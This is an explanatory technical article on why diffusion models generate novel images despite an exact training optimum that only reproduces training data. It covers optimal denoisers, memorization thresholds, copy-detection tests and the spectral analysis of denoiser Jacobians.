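# Why diffusion models generate new images instead of copying their training data

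## Why would a perfectly trained diffusion model only copy?

A diffusion model is a generative model, a program that produces new examples resembling its training data. To make a picture, it starts from random pixel values and removes the noise in small steps until an image is left. Image generators such as DALL·E, Imagen and Stable Diffusion work this way, and engineers use the same method for video, audio and drug design.

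*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as two processes. The forward process gradually turns data into noise, passing through a continuous family of intermediate distributions. The reverse process passes through the same distributions in the opposite order. Adding noise to a picture requires no learning, so the model learns only the reverse process.

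The training objective has an exact solution, and a model that reached it would output only its training images. "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize," the physicist Giulio Biroli said in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity*. In practice, trained models usually produce new images.

### Adding noise and taking it away

It helps to treat an image as a point in a space with one axis for every pixel value. CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small colour photographs for training, has images of 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, so each photograph is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The forward process moves that point at random:

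y = x + σn

Here x is the clean image, n is Gaussian noise drawn independently for every coordinate, and σ is the noise level. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) uses values of σ from 0.002, where the noise is too faint to see, to 80, where the noisy image is practically indistinguishable from pure noise. Many papers also shrink the image as they add noise. Others use flow matching, in which a network predicts the velocity that carries noise towards an image. These versions differ only in how they scale the noisy image and how they measure time, so results about one carry over to the rest.

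The central object is the denoiser, a function D(y; σ) that takes a noisy image and its noise level and estimates the clean image. To train one, engineers pick a training image, add noise at a random level, run the network on the result and penalise the squared error:

E ‖D(x + σn; σ) − x‖²

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image y. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average, with each image weighted by its probability given y. A good denoiser therefore returns a blur when the noise is heavy. Karras and colleagues computed the ideal output for CIFAR-10 and found that it approaches the average of the whole dataset as the noise level σ grows.

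Denoising matters for generation because of an identity that statisticians call Tweedie's formula. Write p(y; σ) for the probability density of noisy images at level σ. The gradient of its logarithm is the score, an arrow at every point of the space showing which way noisy images become more common. The identity is

score(y; σ) = (D(y; σ) − y) / σ²

The vector from a noisy image to its denoised version points in the direction of the score, which is the gradient of the log density. Nobody can write down the density of natural images in 3,072 dimensions, but a network can learn this gradient by training to remove noise, which is an ordinary regression problem.

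Sampling follows the score back from noise. The sampler draws a random array at the highest noise level and then solves

dy/dσ = (y − D(y; σ)) / σ

while σ falls to zero. In its simplest form, a step from σ to a smaller level σ′ replaces y by D + (σ′/σ)(y − D). The step keeps the current estimate of the image and scales down the rest, the estimated noise, in proportion. The sampler of Karras and colleagues needs 35 network evaluations per CIFAR-10 image. There are also samplers that inject fresh noise along the way, but in the deterministic version the starting array settles everything. The same noise always leads to the same picture, which lets researchers compare two denoisers image by image.

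If D is exactly right, this flow passes through every intermediate distribution of the forward process in reverse order, so it ends at the distribution the clean images came from.

### The exact solution on a finite training set

With real data, that last distribution consists only of the N training images x₁, …, x_N, because no one has access to the distribution of all possible photographs. The training loss averages over these images alone. Karras and colleagues derive the best denoiser for this case in a few lines.

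A training image xᵢ produces the noisy image y with a probability density proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). The contribution of the point y to the loss is therefore, up to a constant,

Σᵢ exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) · ‖D − xᵢ‖²

If nothing restricts the function D, its value at y is free whatever its values elsewhere, and the loss is smallest when this sum is smallest at each y separately. The sum is quadratic in D. Setting its derivative to zero gives one solution:

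D(y; σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

This is the empirical optimal denoiser. It is a weighted average of the training images, and the weights depend only on how far each image is from y. By Bayes' rule, wᵢ is the probability that y was originally xᵢ, given that it was originally one of the N training images. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) call a sampler built on this formula the ideal score machine. They compare it to a guessing game in which the player sees a noisy picture and bets on which training image is under the noise.

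In high dimensions, it is very easy to tell which training image a noisy copy came from. Suppose y is a noisy copy of xᵢ, and another training image xⱼ lies at distance Δ from xᵢ. The weight on xⱼ is then typically about exp(−Δ²/2σ²) times the weight on xᵢ. Differences between images add up over thousands of coordinates, so Δ can be large. For example, two CIFAR-sized images that differ by 0.5 in each of their 3,072 values are about 28 apart. At σ = 2, the noise is four times as strong as the difference in any one value, but the second image's weight is still typically around 10⁻⁴² of the first's.

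Measurements on real photographs are consistent with this. In *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) computed the exact solution for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and checked when, for noisy versions of those images, it starts to point at a single training image. This happens before the mixture reaches 20% image and 80% noise. On a two-dimensional toy dataset it happens much later, so low-dimensional intuition is a poor guide here.

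In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) built the empirical optimal denoiser from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and ran it on noisy test images from outside that set. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Below about σ = 0.3, practically every output was a copy, even though the right answer was the original test image. At high noise, the same denoiser behaved much like trained networks, because the best answer there is a coarse average for either method. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes sampling with the exact solution as essentially nearest-neighbour retrieval.

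### Why sampling ends at a training image

A perfectly trained denoiser returns a weighted average of the training images, but sampling ends at a single training image rather than a mixture of several. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to positive feedback. The closer the sample is to one training image, the larger that image's weight becomes, and the more strongly the flow pulls the sample towards it. Falling noise concentrates the weights further, so an image with a small early lead ends up with all the weight.

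The smallest possible training set shows the whole mechanism. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, takes "images" consisting of a single number and a training set of two, −1 and +1. The two weights are proportional to exp(−(y + 1)²/2σ²) and exp(−(y − 1)²/2σ²), and the weighted average simplifies to

D(y; σ) = tanh(y/σ²)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through the origin. For the noisy value y = 0.3, the denoiser returns about 0.29 at σ = 1. This is a compromise between the two training points, because noise of that size could easily have moved either one to 0.3. At σ = 0.3, the denoiser returns about 0.997 for the same input, because +1 is now a little over two noise widths away and −1 is more than four, so the formula puts 99.9% of the weight on +1.

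During sampling y moves as well. The table follows the exact flow for the sample that passes through 0.3 at σ = 1.

| Noise level σ | Position y | Weight on +1 | Denoiser output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At first the sample drifts towards zero, the mean of the data. Around σ = 1 it turns and moves towards the training point on its side of zero. As it gets closer, that point's weight grows, which pulls the sample closer still, until it reaches the point. A sample that starts above zero ends at +1, and one that starts below zero ends at −1. A sample that starts at exactly zero stays there, but random noise has zero probability of starting there.

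Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics via Data Geometry and Denoisers* that a trajectory of the exact flow moves first towards the mean of the data, then towards a local cluster, and finally, for a finite training set, to a single data point.

A shorter argument doesn't require tracking trajectories. The exact flow reverses the forward process, which for a finite training set starts at one of N points with equal probability. The reverse flow must therefore end at the same N points with the same probabilities. Proving that each individual path converges takes more care. *How Do Flow Matching Models Memorize and Generalize in Sample Data Subspaces?* (2024) gives a proof that the endpoints are the training points, up to a finite set of exceptions. Wan and colleagues objected that this proof assumes the paths converge, and they proved that they do.

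In principle, a large enough training set would stop the exact solution from copying, because the average over the training images approaches the average over all images as the set grows. But the number of images needed is impractically large. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) note in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* that it grows exponentially with the dimension.

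### Novelty as a failure to fit

Anything new in a diffusion model's output therefore comes from the network's failure to reach the minimum of its training loss. Bertrand and colleagues showed this directly with a hybrid sampler that follows the exact solution for the first part of the path from noise (time 0) to image (time 1), then a trained network for the rest. Following the exact solution throughout produced exact training images, while following the network throughout produced new ones. When the sampler switched to the network by time 0.2, the results were as novel as the network's own. When it switched at 0.4 or later, the image was already almost the same as the copy, and the network could no longer change it.

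Supervised learning, where a network learns to predict labels from examples, has no such conflict between fitting the training data perfectly and generalizing. The training loss constrains the function only at the N training inputs, so infinitely many functions fit the data perfectly, and some of them also predict well elsewhere. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows that the smallest-norm linear rule that fits noisy training data perfectly can predict almost as well as any rule could, provided the parameter space has far more directions that are unimportant for prediction than there are training examples. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) reports that many standard deep networks fitted perfectly to noisy labels neither fail badly nor approach the best possible accuracy.

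A supervised model with a low training loss may behave well or badly on new data, but in theory a diffusion model with the lowest possible loss can only copy its training images. Gaussian noise can move a training image to any point in the space, so the loss specifies the right output everywhere, and only one function attains the minimum. That minimum is above zero because a noisy image never fully determines which training image it came from.

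The formula defines the exact solution for every possible input, but training covers only some of them. A noise vector in d dimensions almost always has a length close to σ√d, so the noisy versions of a training image lie on a thin shell around it. At most noise levels the shells of different images do not overlap, and the network practically never sees a training input from the gaps between them. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured where large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, depart from the exact solution. On the shells the networks matched it, and bigger networks matched it better. Sampling paths leave the shells after a few steps, and there bigger networks departed from it more. The failure to reach the minimum that produces new images therefore occurs mainly where the network had almost no training,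 which makes the situation somewhat closer to supervised learning than the formula alone would suggest.

To generalize, a model must also produce good samples, because even a network with random weights avoids copying, though its output is worthless. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) therefore defines generalization as having both novelty and fidelity. Novelty is the ability to produce samples that are not copies of training data. Fidelity is the quality of the samples and the closeness of their distribution to the true one. A model that only outputs training images has high fidelity but no novelty.

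In the two-point example, suppose the true data fill the interval from −1 to +1 evenly. Pure noise would scatter samples all over the number line, and copying would return only the two endpoints. A model that generalized would fill the interval and stay inside it. Whether copying counts as high fidelity depends on how distance is measured. Marion and Wu count it as high fidelity, which is reasonable for a large training set and the usual measures of distance between sets of images. Chen uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and by that measure two isolated points are infinitely far from any smooth density on the interval.

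### The networks that do the denoising

The derivation of the exact solution assumed that D could be any function. In practice, D is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. The choice of operations makes some functions easier to learn than others.

Convolution is the oldest of these operations in image work. A convolutional layer computes each output pixel from a small neighbourhood of input pixels and applies the same weights at every position. This gives it locality, meaning that the output at a pixel depends only, or mainly, on nearby input pixels, and translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way. The common practice of padding images with zeros at the border breaks translation equivariance near the edges. Stacking layers widens the receptive field, the set of input pixels that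 can influence one output pixel.

A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages, processes it at each scale and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Many U-Nets also contain attention layers, which update each position with a weighted mixture of information from all positions, so opposite corners of a picture can affect each other in a single step. These layers compute the weights from the content at those positions. A transformer is a network built mainly from attention layers. The diffusion transformer (DiT), the version used for images, cuts the picture into square patches and applies attention among them.

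Inductive bias is anything in the architecture or training that makes a network more likely to learn some functions than others that fit the data equally well. Marion and Wu sort the proposed reasons diffusion models avoid copying into three groups: networks too small for their training sets, effects of the training procedure, and biases of the architecture. The architectural biases are the easiest to see from the formula. Each weight wᵢ depends on the distance between two entire images, so a convolutional network whose receptive field is smaller than the image cannot compute it, however long it trains.

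## When do trained models copy, and when do they generate something new?

Many networks have receptive fields large enough to copy whole images, and whether they do depends largely on how many images they train on. A typical U-Net reproduces its training images when there are a hundred of them and generates new images when there are a hundred thousand. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this change in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* by training pairs of networks on sets of photographs with no images in common.

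### Two networks with no shared images

Kadkhodaie and colleagues used photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, reduced to 80 × 80 pixels. They removed near-duplicates so that nearly identical images would not end up in different training sets. They then drew two non-overlapping sets of N faces, with N increasing tenfold at each step from 1 to 100,000, and trained a separate U-Net on each set. Each network had 7.6 million parameters and a receptive field of 92 × 92 pixels, larger than the image. Finally, they started both networks from the same noise and compared the images they generated.

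With up to 100 training images, each network produced near-exact copies of faces from its own training set. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled particular training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that didn't resemble any image in either training set.

The same thing happened with photographs of bedrooms, and with a plain convolutional network of 21 layers and 700,000 parameters. For bedrooms of 32 × 32 pixels, 20,000 images per network were enough. The two face networks still produced different faces from some starting noise, with their paths separating about halfway through sampling.

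The usual check for overfitting compares a network's error on training images with its error on test images. In this experiment, the two errors were essentially equal at N = 100,000, at every noise level. But these errors are averages, and two quite different denoisers can have the same average error. Test error also covers only noisy versions of real photographs, whereas a sampler repeatedly applies the denoiser to its own intermediate results. If two networks trained on different images reach the same face after all those steps, they must have computed nearly the same function throughout sampling.

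### What agreement leaves open

Agreement between networks is still not proof that they have learned the true distribution. Let D_S be the denoiser that a network learns from a random training set S, D̄ the average of such denoisers over many training sets, and D* the best possible denoiser for the true distribution. Then, for any noisy image y,

E ‖D_S(y) − D*(y)‖² = ‖D̄(y) − D*(y)‖² + E ‖D_S(y) − D̄(y)‖²

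The last term is the variance, which measures how much the result depends on the training set. The split-data experiment estimates it directly, since half the mean squared difference between two independently trained denoisers equals the variance on average. The other term on the right is the squared bias, the error that all the networks share. Nobody can compute it for photographs because D* is unknown. Low variance alone doesn't make a denoiser accurate, since a network that always returned the same grey square would have zero variance but a large bias.

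Kadkhodaie and colleagues explicitly define generalization as near-zero variance, a narrower definition than Marion and Wu's combination of novelty and fidelity. They treat the samples' visual quality as informal evidence that the bias is small.

*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a more realistic example than the grey square. It repeats the experiment with a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on two sets of 30,000 faces. Each architecture gave similar results on both sets. The best linear denoiser was even more consistent, because it depends only on the mean and covariance of the images, which were nearly the same in both sets. But a linear denoiser can only generate samples from a Gaussian distribution, and photographs of faces do not follow one, so the most consistent of the three methods certainly generates the wrong distribution.

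The agreement also weakens in fine detail. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compares two U-Nets trained on separate sets of 100,000 CelebA faces by giving both the same noisy inputs. The networks produced similar images when they started from heavy noise, but their outputs diverged at low noise, where the input is already close to a clean photograph. They had learned a common overall structure for faces but not exactly the same function.

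### Agreement across architectures

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked whether different kinds of diffusion model agree when they train on the same data. They compared seven models trained on CIFAR-10, including U-Nets and a transformer. The models used different losses, noise processes and deterministic samplers, and some learned from scratch while others learned by imitating an existing model.

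Zhang and colleagues compared outputs using SSCD, a neural network trained to detect copied images. SSCD turns each image into a list of features, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists. They counted two images as matching if their similarity exceeded 0.6. Even the least similar pair of models produced matching images from 70% of starting noises. Two other families of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, showed no such agreement.

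Because all seven models were trained on the same photographs, this result alone can't distinguish learning from copying. Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found high agreement between models when the set was either small or large. The models trained on few images agreed because they all approximated the empirical optimal denoiser and copied the same pictures, whereas those trained on many images produced new ones.

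Zhang and colleagues concluded that models in the second situation learn the true distribution. In one test, they generated the training images with an existing diffusion model, so the true distribution was known. A second model trained on these images produced the same image as the first from 80% of starting noises. This shows that a diffusion model can recover a distribution from samples, at least approximately. The test is weaker evidence about photographs, because a distribution that one diffusion model generates is presumably easy for another to learn.

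Agreement across architectures also has limits. When Zhang and colleagues used the models to fill in missing parts of images, U-Nets still agreed with U-Nets and transformers with transformers, but agreement between the two types dropped noticeably. They suggest that the task gives the networks inputs unlike those they were trained on, for which different architectures need not behave alike.

### How many images can a network copy?

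The simplest explanation for the change from copying to generating new images is that the training set becomes too large for the model to memorize. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, along with the idea that memorization and generalization are mutually exclusive.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured how small a training set must be before a model starts copying it. They trained the CIFAR-10 network of Karras and colleagues, which has about 56 million parameters, on training sets of different sizes. With all 50,000 images, none of 10,000 generated images was a copy. Copies were very rare with 20,000 or 10,000 training images and became noticeable at 5,000. With 1,000 training images, more than 90% of the generated images were copies after training ten times longer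 than usual.

Gu and colleagues then defined a model's "effective memorization" as the largest training set for which at least 90% of the model's outputs are copies. The table gives their estimates for CIFAR-10, again with long training.

| Images and network | Largest training set with 90% copies |
|---|---|
| 32 × 32 pixels, standard network | about 1,000 |
| 16 × 16 pixels, standard network | just over 4,000 |
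| 8 × 8 pixels, standard network | about 8,000 |
| 32 × 32 pixels, 2.5 times as wide (219 million parameters) | about 5,000 |
| 32 × 32 pixels, six times as many blocks per resolution (138 million parameters) | 1,000 to 2,000 |

Smaller images are easier to copy, and wider networks copy more. Adding depth increases copying much less, and beyond a certain point, adding blocks reduced it. On the same training set, one standard U-Net design copied in over 90% of its outputs and another in about 45%. With 1,000 training images, strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, cut copying from 92% to about 1%.

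So capacity in this sense can't be measured by counting parameters. The network has 56 million parameters, and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images contain only about 15 million pixel values, yet even very long training did not make the network copy most of the images.

An experiment with labels provides the clearest evidence that storage is not the only limit on copying. Gu and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 training images its own label, unrelated to the image's content, and supplied these labels to the network during training and sampling. More than 65% of the outputs were copies, compared with none from the same type of network without labels. Each label identifies the image to retrieve, which the network otherwise has to infer from the noisy image. The layer that processes the labels also adds parameters, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels themselves.

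Hunt and colleagues give a theoretical reason why identification matters. They study denoisers given by formulas, in which each pixel has access to only part of the information in the noisy image. Picking out one of N equally likely training images takes ln N nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or 10.8 nats for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. They show that such a denoiser copies when the information available to a pixel about the clean image exceeds ln N, and generalizes when it falls short. A larger training set helps prevent copying by raising this threshold, and noise helps by reducing the available information.

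### When copying gives the lower loss

A network too small to store every training image might still store some of them. To explain why it doesn't, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues propose in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) that training favours whichever strategy gives the lower training loss at the network's size. They test this in a setting simple enough to calculate.

The data come from K round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, each with standard deviation s. The denoiser is the optimal one for a mixture of M such clusters, and it learns their centres and shared width. With M = K it can represent the true distribution, and with M = N, the number of training examples, it can centre one cluster on each example and copy them all.

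Now compare two strategies by how far their training loss exceeds the minimum. A denoiser that has learned the true distribution cannot tell exactly which example is under the noise, and at noise level σ its excess loss is approximately

d s² / (1 + s²/σ²)

A denoiser that stores M of the N examples does well on those and badly on the rest. Its excess loss is approximately

C (1 − M/N) d s², with C between 1 and 2

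At low noise, the true denoiser has almost no excess loss, so copying M of the N training images gives a lower loss only if M is close to N. At high noise, copying gives a lower loss at a much smaller M. Averaging the loss over noise levels gives a single crossover, at a value of M proportional to N.

As predicted, more than half of the trained denoisers' outputs were copies once M reached about four fifths of N. The calculation located this transition to within one or two clusters, but Buchanan and colleagues had chosen the weighting of the noise levels to fit the observed transitions, so the fraction of four fifths is partly fitted. The real test of the hypothesis is whether the transition point is proportional to N, and the experiments showed that it is.

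This explains why a model with limited capacity might learn the true distribution instead of storing as many examples as it can. But the model here was built so that it could represent the true denoiser. No one knows whether a network can do that for photographs, and a model that fails to copy may produce bad images instead of good new ones.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) shows such a failure in models trained on strings of symbols from an artificial grammar. With fewer than 4,096 training strings, the model's output became grammatical only when it began to copy. With more strings, the model first generated new grammatical strings and started copying later in training. In between, two models trained on separate sets learned the same score. Whether a model copies therefore depends on training time as well as the size of the training set. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire,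 Urfin and colleagues, 2025) finds that the training time before copying starts grows in proportion to the number of training images.

### How researchers detect copies

All these thresholds depend on what counts as a copy. The usual test is the one-third rule, which counts an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second-nearest. Yoon and colleagues introduced this rule, and Dodson and colleagues applied it to the empirical optimal denoiser. According to Gu and colleagues, the factor of one third agrees well with human judgement. Using a ratio avoids choosing one cut-off distance for all images, which would be difficult because plain images tend to lie closer together than detailed ones.

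Researchers choose the cut-off, so percentages from different papers are not always comparable. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, uses a ratio of two thirds, which counts many more images as copies. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) points out that the percentage also doesn't show how many different training images a model copies, since a model that returned the same training image every time would score 100%.

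The ratio test can miss copies of duplicated images. If the training set contains two nearly identical versions of a photograph, a copy of one is about equally close to both, so the test classifies it as new. Pixel distances can also miss a copy that is shifted or cropped. And a picture can be assembled from copied pieces without being close to any one training image. Kadkhodaie and colleagues saw this when a network trained on 100 bedroom photographs combined patches from different ones.

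Tests based on features, such as SSCD, are meant to recognise copies despite changes of this kind. But their results depend on the network that computes the features and on another cut-off, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.6 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet. Buchanan and colleagues object that these tests replace the question of what a copy is with the equally difficult question of what the features represent.

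Another approach compares a model's outputs with both its training examples and held-out examples, which it has never seen. If the model has learned the true distribution, its outputs should be equally close to both. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) applies this test to sets of 20 brain measurements. When the training and held-out data were matched in size and composition, an output's nearest neighbour was a training example about 50% of the time, as expected without copying. This test needs no similarity cut-off, but a handful of copies among thousands of outputs would barely change the result.

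A test on a limited sample can miss rare copies. Gu and colleagues found no copies in 10,000 outputs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. They also cite work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who recovered 200 to 300 training images from about a million outputs of earlier diffusion models.

Image-quality scores can't be used to detect copying. The most common one, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. Gu and colleagues found that models that copied heavily had close to optimal scores, as expected, since their outputs reproduced real photographs.

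### Measuring dependence on the training set

A newer method measures how strongly a model's output depends on its training set, without having to decide what counts as a copy. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) imagine many models, each trained on a different random sample of images. They define "model information" as the amount that one generated image reveals about which model produced it. The image identifies its model if the models copy, but reveals nothing about its source if they have all learned the same distribution.

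Information of this kind is usually very hard to estimate in high dimensions, but for diffusion models it reduces to a comparison of denoisers. In the notation used here, it equals

∫ E ‖D_S(y) − D̄(y)‖² σ⁻³ dσ

where y is a noisy version of an image generated by the model D_S, and D̄ now gives more weight to the models more likely to have produced y. This is essentially the variance from the split-data experiment, added up over all noise levels. Four networks for each setting proved to be enough for a stable estimate.

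Pai and colleagues trained U-Nets with 7 to 83 million parameters on 10 to 100,000 ImageNet images at 64 × 64 pixels. As the number of training images, N, increased, model information stayed high while the networks copied, fell around a critical training-set size, and then declined roughly as 1/N towards a floor. By the one-third test, about half the outputs were copies when the training set was a quarter of the critical size, and none were when it was just above that size. For a network with 32 million parameters, the critical size was only about 600 images.

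Across four datasets, networks with ten times as many parameters had critical sizes only two to three times as large. In the simple model of Buchanan and colleagues, by contrast, the number of examples a denoiser can copy grows in direct proportion to its size. Pai and colleagues also used curves fitted to only the three smaller network sizes to predict the results for the largest network when trained on 250,000 images. Model information came within 7% of the prediction and FID within 15%, and the network produced no copies.

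The networks never become identical, and on ImageNet the floor was above 200 nats, compared with a maximum of more than 66,000. Part of the floor is estimation error, and part comes from random differences between training runs, which remain even when every network trains on the same images. The factor σ⁻³ also gives great weight to small disagreements at low noise, where networks trained on separate sets of faces diverged.

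Image quality did not improve steadily as the training set grew and copying disappeared. FID, for which lower is better, fell while the networks were copying, because a larger set of copied photographs covers more of the true distribution. FID rose to a peak just after copying stopped, when the images were new but blurred. The images became realistic only with many more training images. A network can therefore be well past copying and still be far from the true distribution.

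## What does a trained denoiser do to a noisy image?

Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces learn nearly the same function. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that this function breaks a noisy image down into patterns, keeps those that stand out from the noise and suppresses the rest. Older denoising methods do this too, but mostly with patterns that engineers choose in advance. The trained networks use patterns that vary with the image and follow its contours.

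### The Jacobian as a filter

The Jacobian J(y) of a denoiser at a noisy image y is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output pixel i changes when input pixel j changes. For a greyscale image of 80 × 80 pixels, the table has 6,400 rows and 6,400 columns.

The table is exactly symmetric for the optimal denoiser and roughly symmetric for trained networks. When it is symmetric, it has 6,400 eigenvectors at right angles to one another, each a pattern of 80 × 80 pixels. Adding a little of the pattern e_k to the input adds λ_k times as much of the same pattern to the output, where λ_k is the eigenvalue. The denoiser therefore keeps patterns with eigenvalues near 1 and removes those with eigenvalues near 0.

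Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed all additive constants from their networks. The output of such a network is exactly the Jacobian times the input:

D(y) = J(y) y = Σ_k λ_k(y) ⟨y, e_k(y)⟩ e_k(y)

Here ⟨y, e_k⟩ is the coefficient of the pattern e_k, or how much of that pattern the noisy image y contains. The denoiser multiplies each coefficient by a shrinkage factor λ_k, then adds up the patterns weighted by the results. Both the patterns and the factors depend on y, whereas the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser, uses the same ones for every image. In networks that keep their additive constants, the eigenvalues λ_k describe only how the output responds to small changes in the image.

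For the optimal denoiser, the Jacobian has a statistical meaning. Differentiating the formula that links the denoiser to the score gives

J(y) = Cov[x | y] / σ²

The covariance describes how the clean images that could have produced y differ from one another. This is easy to check with the training set of −1 and +1, whose optimal denoiser is D = tanh(y/σ²). Its slope is (1 − D²)/σ², and 1 − D² is the variance of a quantity that is either −1 or +1 and has mean D. At y = 0.3, the slope is 0.92 when σ = 1 but only 0.06 when σ = 0.3, because the clean value is then almost certainly +1. At y = 0 and σ = 0.3, the slope is about 11, because a small change in y makes one of the two values much more likely than the other. So a "shrinkage" factor can exceed 1 where more than one clean image is plausible.

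The formula also gives the optimal denoiser's expected squared error, which is the noise variance times the sum of the eigenvalues:

E ‖D(y) − x‖² = σ² E Σ_k λ_k(y)

Returning a noisy 80 × 80 image unchanged gives an error of 6,400σ², while an optimal denoiser whose eigenvalues add up to 100 has an error of 100σ². Low error therefore requires most of the eigenvalues to be close to zero, with only a few large ones.

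A network that generalizes is distinguished by which patterns it keeps, and small eigenvalues alone are not a sign of generalization. When the empirical optimal denoiser receives a training image with little noise, for example, it gives practically all the weight to that image, so the covariance and all its eigenvalues are close to zero. *On inductive biases that enable generalization of diffusion transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a standard colour U-Net trained on ten images had a few eigenvalues far above the rest, with eigenvectors that resembled the picture itself.

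The few large eigenvalues matter for the quality of generated images. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, measured the top ten eigenvalues of three transformers trained on ImageNet. The models that generated better images had larger top eigenvalues, although their denoising errors were practically indistinguishable. Graikos and colleagues then changed the training of a small model. Strengthening its response along the leading eigenvectors improved FID from 59.8 to 54.4. Weakening its response to random patterns instead improved FID to 56.1, and doing both improved it to 52.4. A good denoiser seems to need to respond strongly to a few patterns and weakly to the others.

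### Why a sparse basis gives low error

A set of patterns at right angles to one another that can build any image is an orthonormal basis. To see why the choice of basis matters, suppose it is fixed, and consider one pattern. Let c be its coefficient in the clean image. The noise adds a random number with variance σ², whichever basis is in use. If the denoiser multiplies the noisy coefficient by λ, the expected squared error is

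(1 − λ)² c² + λ² σ²

The first term is signal that the denoiser loses, and the second is noise that it lets through. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best factor:

λ = c² / (c² + σ²)

The error at this value is λσ². The table shows three coefficients with σ = 1.

| Clean coefficient c | Shrinkage factor λ | Signal lost | Noise kept | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
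| 2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The total error is 1.99. Keeping everything would give an error of 3, and deleting everything an error of 104.25.

Each large coefficient adds about σ² to the error and each small one adds about its own square, so the error is low when an image has few large coefficients. Suppose the squares of an image's 100 coefficients add up to 100, again with σ = 1. If one coefficient is 10 and the others are zero, the error is 0.99. If all 100 coefficients equal 1, the error is 50. Both cases can describe the same image with the same noise, written in different bases. A basis is called sparse for an image if most of the image's coefficients in that basis are close to zero.

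This rule is an "oracle" because it uses the clean coefficient, which a real denoiser doesn't know. A practical rule comes close without it, by setting noisy coefficients with magnitude below a fixed threshold to zero and moving the rest towards zero by that threshold. David Donoho and Iain Johnstone proved that the error of this thresholding is larger than the oracle's by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of pixels. *Beyond sparse denoising in frames* (Cuvelle-Magar and Mallat, 2025) reviews this classical theorem.

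### From sparsity to the slope of the error curve

The speed at which the coefficients shrink determines how fast the error falls as the noise is reduced. Sort the coefficients from largest to smallest, and suppose the square of the k-th is proportional to k^−(α+1). A larger α means a sparser image. The number M of coefficients above the noise level satisfies M^−(α+1) ≈ σ², so

M ≈ σ^(−2/(α+1))

The noise that comes through with these M coefficients is about Mσ². The signal lost with the others is the sum of k^−(α+1) beyond M, which is proportional to M^−α. Both are proportional to the same power of the noise variance:

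error ∝ (σ²)^(α/(α+1))

A log-log plot of the error against the noise variance is therefore a straight line with slope α/(α+1). Reducing the noise variance a thousandfold reduces the error about 32-fold if α = 1, 100-fold if α = 2 and 250-fold if α = 4. Researchers can use the slope to test a network against theory without knowing the exact optimal denoiser, though the errors of two denoisers with the same slope can still differ by a constant factor.

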